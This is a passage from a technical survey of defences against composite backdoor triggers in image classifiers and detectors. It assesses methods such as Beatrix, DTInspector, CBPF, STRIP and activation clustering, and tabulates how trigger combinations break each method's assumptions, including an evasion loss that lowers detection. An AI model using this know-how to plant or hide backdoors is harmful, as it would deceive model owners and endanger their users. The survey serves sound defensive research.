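An entry on the diagonal of $G$ measures how strongly one channel responds over the whole image. An entry off the diagonal multiplies the responses of two channels at each position and adds up the products, so it is large when both respond strongly in the same places. Beatrix also uses higher orders,

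$$G^{p} = \left(v^{p}\,(v^{p})^{\top}\right)^{1/p}$$

where the powers apply to each number separately. Higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations. Most of the experiments use orders 1 to 4.

For every label, the defender needs a small set of clean images, 30 in most of the tests. Beatrix computes the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) of each matrix entry over these images, and accepts values within 10 MADs of the median. For a new image, it measures how far each entry lies outside the accepted range and averages the results. The defender sets a threshold on this average, for example one that 95% of clean images stay below.

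*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* reports a test of Beatrix on the airplane-and-car backdoor. At a threshold that flagged 5% of clean images, Beatrix flagged 92.11% of the images with the trigger. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random triggered image gets a higher score than a random clean one, was 96.88%. A statistical test that checks whether the images given one label form two distinct groups identified "bird" as the only suspicious label.

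This is good evidence that the backdoor leaves a trace in the activations, but it comes from one trigger on one dataset. The paper also doesn't describe a control with harmless joined pictures. If the clean images were ordinary photographs, Beatrix may have flagged the joined ones partly because of the edge between the halves or because two objects share the picture. Testing pictures that join halves of two birds, or half a bird with half a frog, would show how much of the 92% comes from the backdoor. The same problem could arise with a face recogniser, where any photograph of two people could look unusual compared with single portraits.

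When the trigger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real detections. If one in 1,000 images that the model labels "bird" contains the trigger, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms for each image with the trigger. Beatrix also needs images that contain the trigger, so it can't show that a model is clean before deployment if the test set contains only single objects. An auditor could run it on images that combine pairs of classes, but would then face the same search as before.

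An attacker who controls training can also try to evade detection. The researchers tested this with triggers that differ from image to image, adding a loss that pulls the Gram matrices of triggered images towards those of the target class. On CIFAR-10, a moderate weight on this loss reduced detection to 83.3% at a 5% false-alarm rate, while the model kept 89.8% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 94.6%. A higher weight reduced detection to 40.5% but also cut clean accuracy to 69.5%. Lin and colleagues' training already pulls triggered images towards the target class, and Beatrix still detected most of them. It is unknown whether it would still do so if an attacker tuned a composite backdoor to evade it.

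### Methods that inspect the training data

An owner who still has the training data can look for the poisoned images in it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) observe in *Confidence Matters* that a model with an effective backdoor is usually more confident about poisoned training images than about clean ones. For each label, their method, DTInspector, takes the 50 images with the highest confidence and the 50 with the lowest. It searches for a patch that changes the model's answer on the high-confidence images, then applies the same patch to the low-confidence ones.

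If a label is clean, a patch that changes the model's answer on the confident images should also work on the clean images. If the confident images contain a trigger, the easiest way to change the answer is to cover part of the trigger, and a patch that does this has little effect on clean images. A label is therefore suspicious if its patch rarely carries over to clean images.

Unlike Neural Cleanse, the method doesn't depend much on the size of the trigger. It detected a patch of 22 by 22 pixels, almost half of a CIFAR-10 image, while Neural Cleanse failed on patches of 13 by 13 pixels or larger. Across the basic attacks, the method gave the right result for 16 of 17 combinations of attack and dataset.

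Wang and colleagues cite the composite attack, but their main experiments don't include it. Their method could work in principle, because covering the car in an airplane-and-car picture should stop the model from answering "bird". But the picture contains strong evidence for two other classes, so the model may be less confident about it than about an ordinary bird. In their tests with a patch, detection worked at an attack success rate of 72% but failed at 66%, so a weak composite backdoor might go undetected. A customer also can't use the method if the supplier doesn't share the training data.

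*CBPF* (Xia, Hong and Wang, 2024) uses a combination of triggers to find other kinds of poisoned data, although its title can suggest a defence against composite backdoors. The defender first trains a model briefly and measures the gap between its two highest outputs for each image. On CIFAR-10, the defender treats the 3% of images with the largest gap as probably poisoned and the 1% with the smallest gap as probably clean.

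The defender then adds their own harmless trigger to both groups and gives each group a new label. After more training, the model should give one new label to images with both the attacker's and the defender's triggers, and the other to images with only the defender's. The defender can therefore add their trigger to the whole training set and use the model's labels to separate poisoned images from clean ones. On CIFAR-10, this found an average of 99.9% of the poisoned images across six attacks.

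None of those six attacks used a composite trigger, so the result isn't evidence that the method can find one. The method might struggle if features of A and B reduce the gap between the two highest outputs. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that it loses more clean images when the attacker has poisoned a smaller share of the data than the method sets aside at the start. They set aside 3%, while 0.08% of the images in Lin and colleagues' face data were poisoned.

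In one control experiment relevant to composite triggers, they left out the clean images with the defender's trigger, and the model wrongly classified up to 46.5% of clean images as poisoned. It often reacted to the defender's trigger alone, much as language models trained without incomplete triggers reacted to a single word.

### Three detection tests on the multi-label attack

Chen and colleagues tested several existing defences on their own attack, mostly with the COCO trigger of a person, a car and a traffic light. One of these defences, STRIP, blends a suspicious image with various clean images. The model's answers to the blends vary if the suspicious image is clean, but stay the same if it contains a strong patch trigger.

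Chen and colleagues expected blending images to disrupt the trigger of a backdoor that removes a label, so that the traffic light would reappear in the model's output. But when they blended one image containing the trigger with 50 others, the traffic light did not stand out. They attribute this to the person and car remaining visible in the blended images, which kept the backdoor active.

If a person and a car remain recognisable after blending, a clean model should often recognise the traffic light too. Running the same blended images through a clean model would show whether failing to recognise it was unusual. STRIP does not normally include this comparison, and one image is too few to measure how often it would fail.

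They also used Grad-CAM, which produces a saliency map of the parts of an image that most affect a given label. For the missing traffic light, the map highlighted the traffic light itself. For a backdoor that adds "truck", it mostly highlighted the car. A defender looking for a separate trigger region would see nothing suspicious in either map, and the added label would look as if the model had simply mistaken the car for a truck.

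Hiding the objects one at a time, which Chen and colleagues did not try, would test the combination more directly. If the traffic light reappears in the answer when the defender covers the person, the person's presence is causing the model to omit it. An image with five objects needs only five such tests. However, covering an object can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

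The third test was activation clustering, which collects the activations of all training images with a given label and divides them into two groups. If the label is the target of a backdoor, the poisoned images should form a small, separate group. For "truck", the two groups contained 56% and 44% of the images, and the plots for "TV" and "dog" looked similar. The poisoned images are street scenes, like many real photographs of trucks, so there is little reason for them to form a separate group.

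This test applies only to backdoors that add a label. When the attacker deletes "traffic light" from an image's annotation, that image is left out when the defender clusters the images labelled "traffic light".

### Attempts to remove the backdoor

Chen and colleagues also tried to repair a backdoored ML-Decoder model with 5,000 clean COCO images. They kept the feature-extraction layers fixed and retrained the rest for five passes through the data. The attack still succeeded 65% of the time, down from about 90%.

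They suggest that the clean images contained too few examples of the trigger. If the trigger is as common there as in the training set, about 75 of the 5,000 images show it with the correct labels. That was evidently enough to weaken the backdoor. Choosing more images with several objects, or retraining the whole model, might work better. The multi-label defence by Lee and colleagues goes further by resetting part of the weights before retraining.

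Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images, because a patch backdoor often relies on such neurons. On this attack, however, the ASR rose as Chen and colleagues removed more neurons. They suspect that the pruned neurons had helped suppress the backdoor, having learned from correctly labelled images that show only part of the trigger.

A simpler explanation for the increase in attack success rate (ASR) is that pruning made the model worse at recognising traffic lights. The backdoor makes a traffic light disappear, so a light missed because of this damage also counts as a successful attack. Mean average precision (mAP) fell during pruning, which suggests that such damage occurred. Pruning a clean model by the same amount would show how much of the increase in ASR is unrelated to the backdoor.

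The last method was preprocessing, which changes images to try to make a trigger unrecognisable. Chen and colleagues used six image transformations and retrained the whole model on 10,000 transformed clean images. The ASR fell from 90% to 38%, but mAP fell from 90 to 70, a loss few owners would accept.

The fall in ASR is still notable, because poorer recognition should have raised it. But the experiment also used more clean images and more retraining than the repair described above, so it doesn't show whether the transformations weakened the backdoor or whether retraining alone would have done so with less damage.

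### Checking labels and errors by combination

A label-only attack may be most vulnerable to a check of the labels. A second annotator who doesn't work for the same contractor can relabel a random sample. If the attacker has falsified 1.5% of the COCO annotations, a sample of 200 images has about a 95% chance of including at least one. For VOC, where the share is 5%, about 60 images give the same chance.

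One false label looks like an annotator's mistake, so the owner needs a sample large enough to show a pattern. Among 1,000 relabelled COCO images, about 15 should contain a person, a car and a traffic light, and the original labels would omit the traffic light in all of them. If annotators overlooked one traffic light in five, the chance of missing all 15 would be about one in 30 billion. The pattern would be less obvious if the attacker had falsified the labels of only some of these images.

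An owner can look for the same pattern in the model's errors. Evaluations usually report a single recall figure for each category, such as "car". The owner can instead compare each category's recall in photographs with and without each other category, which takes 380 comparisons for the 20 categories of VOC and 6,320 for the 80 of COCO. For ML-Decoder on VOC 2007, Chen and colleagues' results imply that a backdoored model's recall for cars would be at most about 20% in photographs that also show a person, compared with about 90% for a clean model.

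The COCO trigger has three components, so a comparison with one other object at a time would show a smaller effect. Testing every pair of other objects takes 246,480 comparisons, but most of these combinations occur in few or no photographs. The check also needs validation labels from someone other than the suspect annotator, whose false labels would agree with the model's planted errors.

### Object detectors

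For object detectors, the defender has to search over arrangements of objects as well as their categories. COCO has 3,160 possible pairs of categories, so trying just four arrangements of each pair means testing 12,640 cases. Pasting an umbrella at a person's side would not reveal a backdoor that requires the umbrella to be overhead.

Scanners for object detectors, including Django and ODSCAN, rely on trigger inversion, so they would probably have the same difficulty as other inversion methods with a trigger made of two large, familiar objects.

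Reviewing false detections could work better when the trigger occurs naturally. In Zhao and colleagues' attack, the detector labels a person under an umbrella as a stop sign, and about 75 of COCO's 5,000 validation images should contain that arrangement. If the backdoor worked on most of them, a list of false stop signs would include dozens of people under umbrellas. This wouldn't help with a combination that is absent from the validation set.

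### Why every method needs an assumption

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from an ordinary feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. In one experiment, they pasted hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to classify them as cats. The training images looked plausible and every label was correct, so it isn't clear what a detector should have flagged.

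They also give a tennis ball as an example of a natural trigger, since adding one to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball".

A search for backdoors that depend on combinations can also flag correct behavior. Suppose a scene classifier has the labels "sand", "sea" and "beach". It should label an image with both sand and sea as "beach", so a search for pairs that produce a third label would flag this correct rule. A classifier that labels an image with an airplane and a car as "bird" follows the same pattern, and only knowledge of what the labels mean shows that it is wrong.

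Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature $\phi$ as anything that is either present or absent in an image. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average output of models on images with the feature when exactly $k$ training images contain it. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more such image:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

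A patch is strong in this sense because a model can learn it from a few examples, but a composite trigger may not be. Lin and colleagues needed about 9% of the CIFAR-10 training data to reach an ASR of 80.8%, so each poisoned image probably had a small effect, and an ordinary feature could easily be stronger than the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a stronger feature would itself be a better trigger, so a defender has no reason to prefer the weaker one. This is persuasive if the defender knows nothing about the task. But a model's owner usually knows that a tennis ball should count as evidence for "tennis ball", and that an airplane and a car should not count as evidence for "bird". This knowledge is also an assumption about the data, but it is a reasonable one for models with clearly defined labels.

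The other methods make narrower assumptions, which a combination of ordinary objects can violate in different ways:

| Method | Main assumption | How a combination can violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Global prediction frequency | Two classes should not produce a third label, and the defender can combine them as the attacker did | The trigger has three components or needs a particular layout |
| Beatrix | Triggered images have different activations from clean images with the same label | Training makes the activations similar |
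| DTInspector | The model is most confident about poisoned images | The components' own labels reduce its confidence |
| CBPF | Poisoned images have the largest gap between the two highest outputs early in training | The network learns the combination slowly |
| STRIP | Blending affects triggered and clean images differently | The objects in the trigger and other objects survive blending equally well |
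| Saliency maps | The target label depends on a visible trigger region | The map highlights the affected object or a similar one |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned images form a small group under the target label | They resemble clean images, or the attack has removed the label |
| Retraining on clean images | The images contain enough evidence against the backdoor | The combination is rare |
| Pruning | The backdoor uses neurons that clean images seldom activate | The components are themselves ordinary classes |
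| Preprocessing | Transformations damage the trigger more than the objects | The objects are the trigger |
| Relabelling a sample | The second annotator is independent, and the labels have clear definitions | The attacker falsifies few images, or supplies only the finished model |
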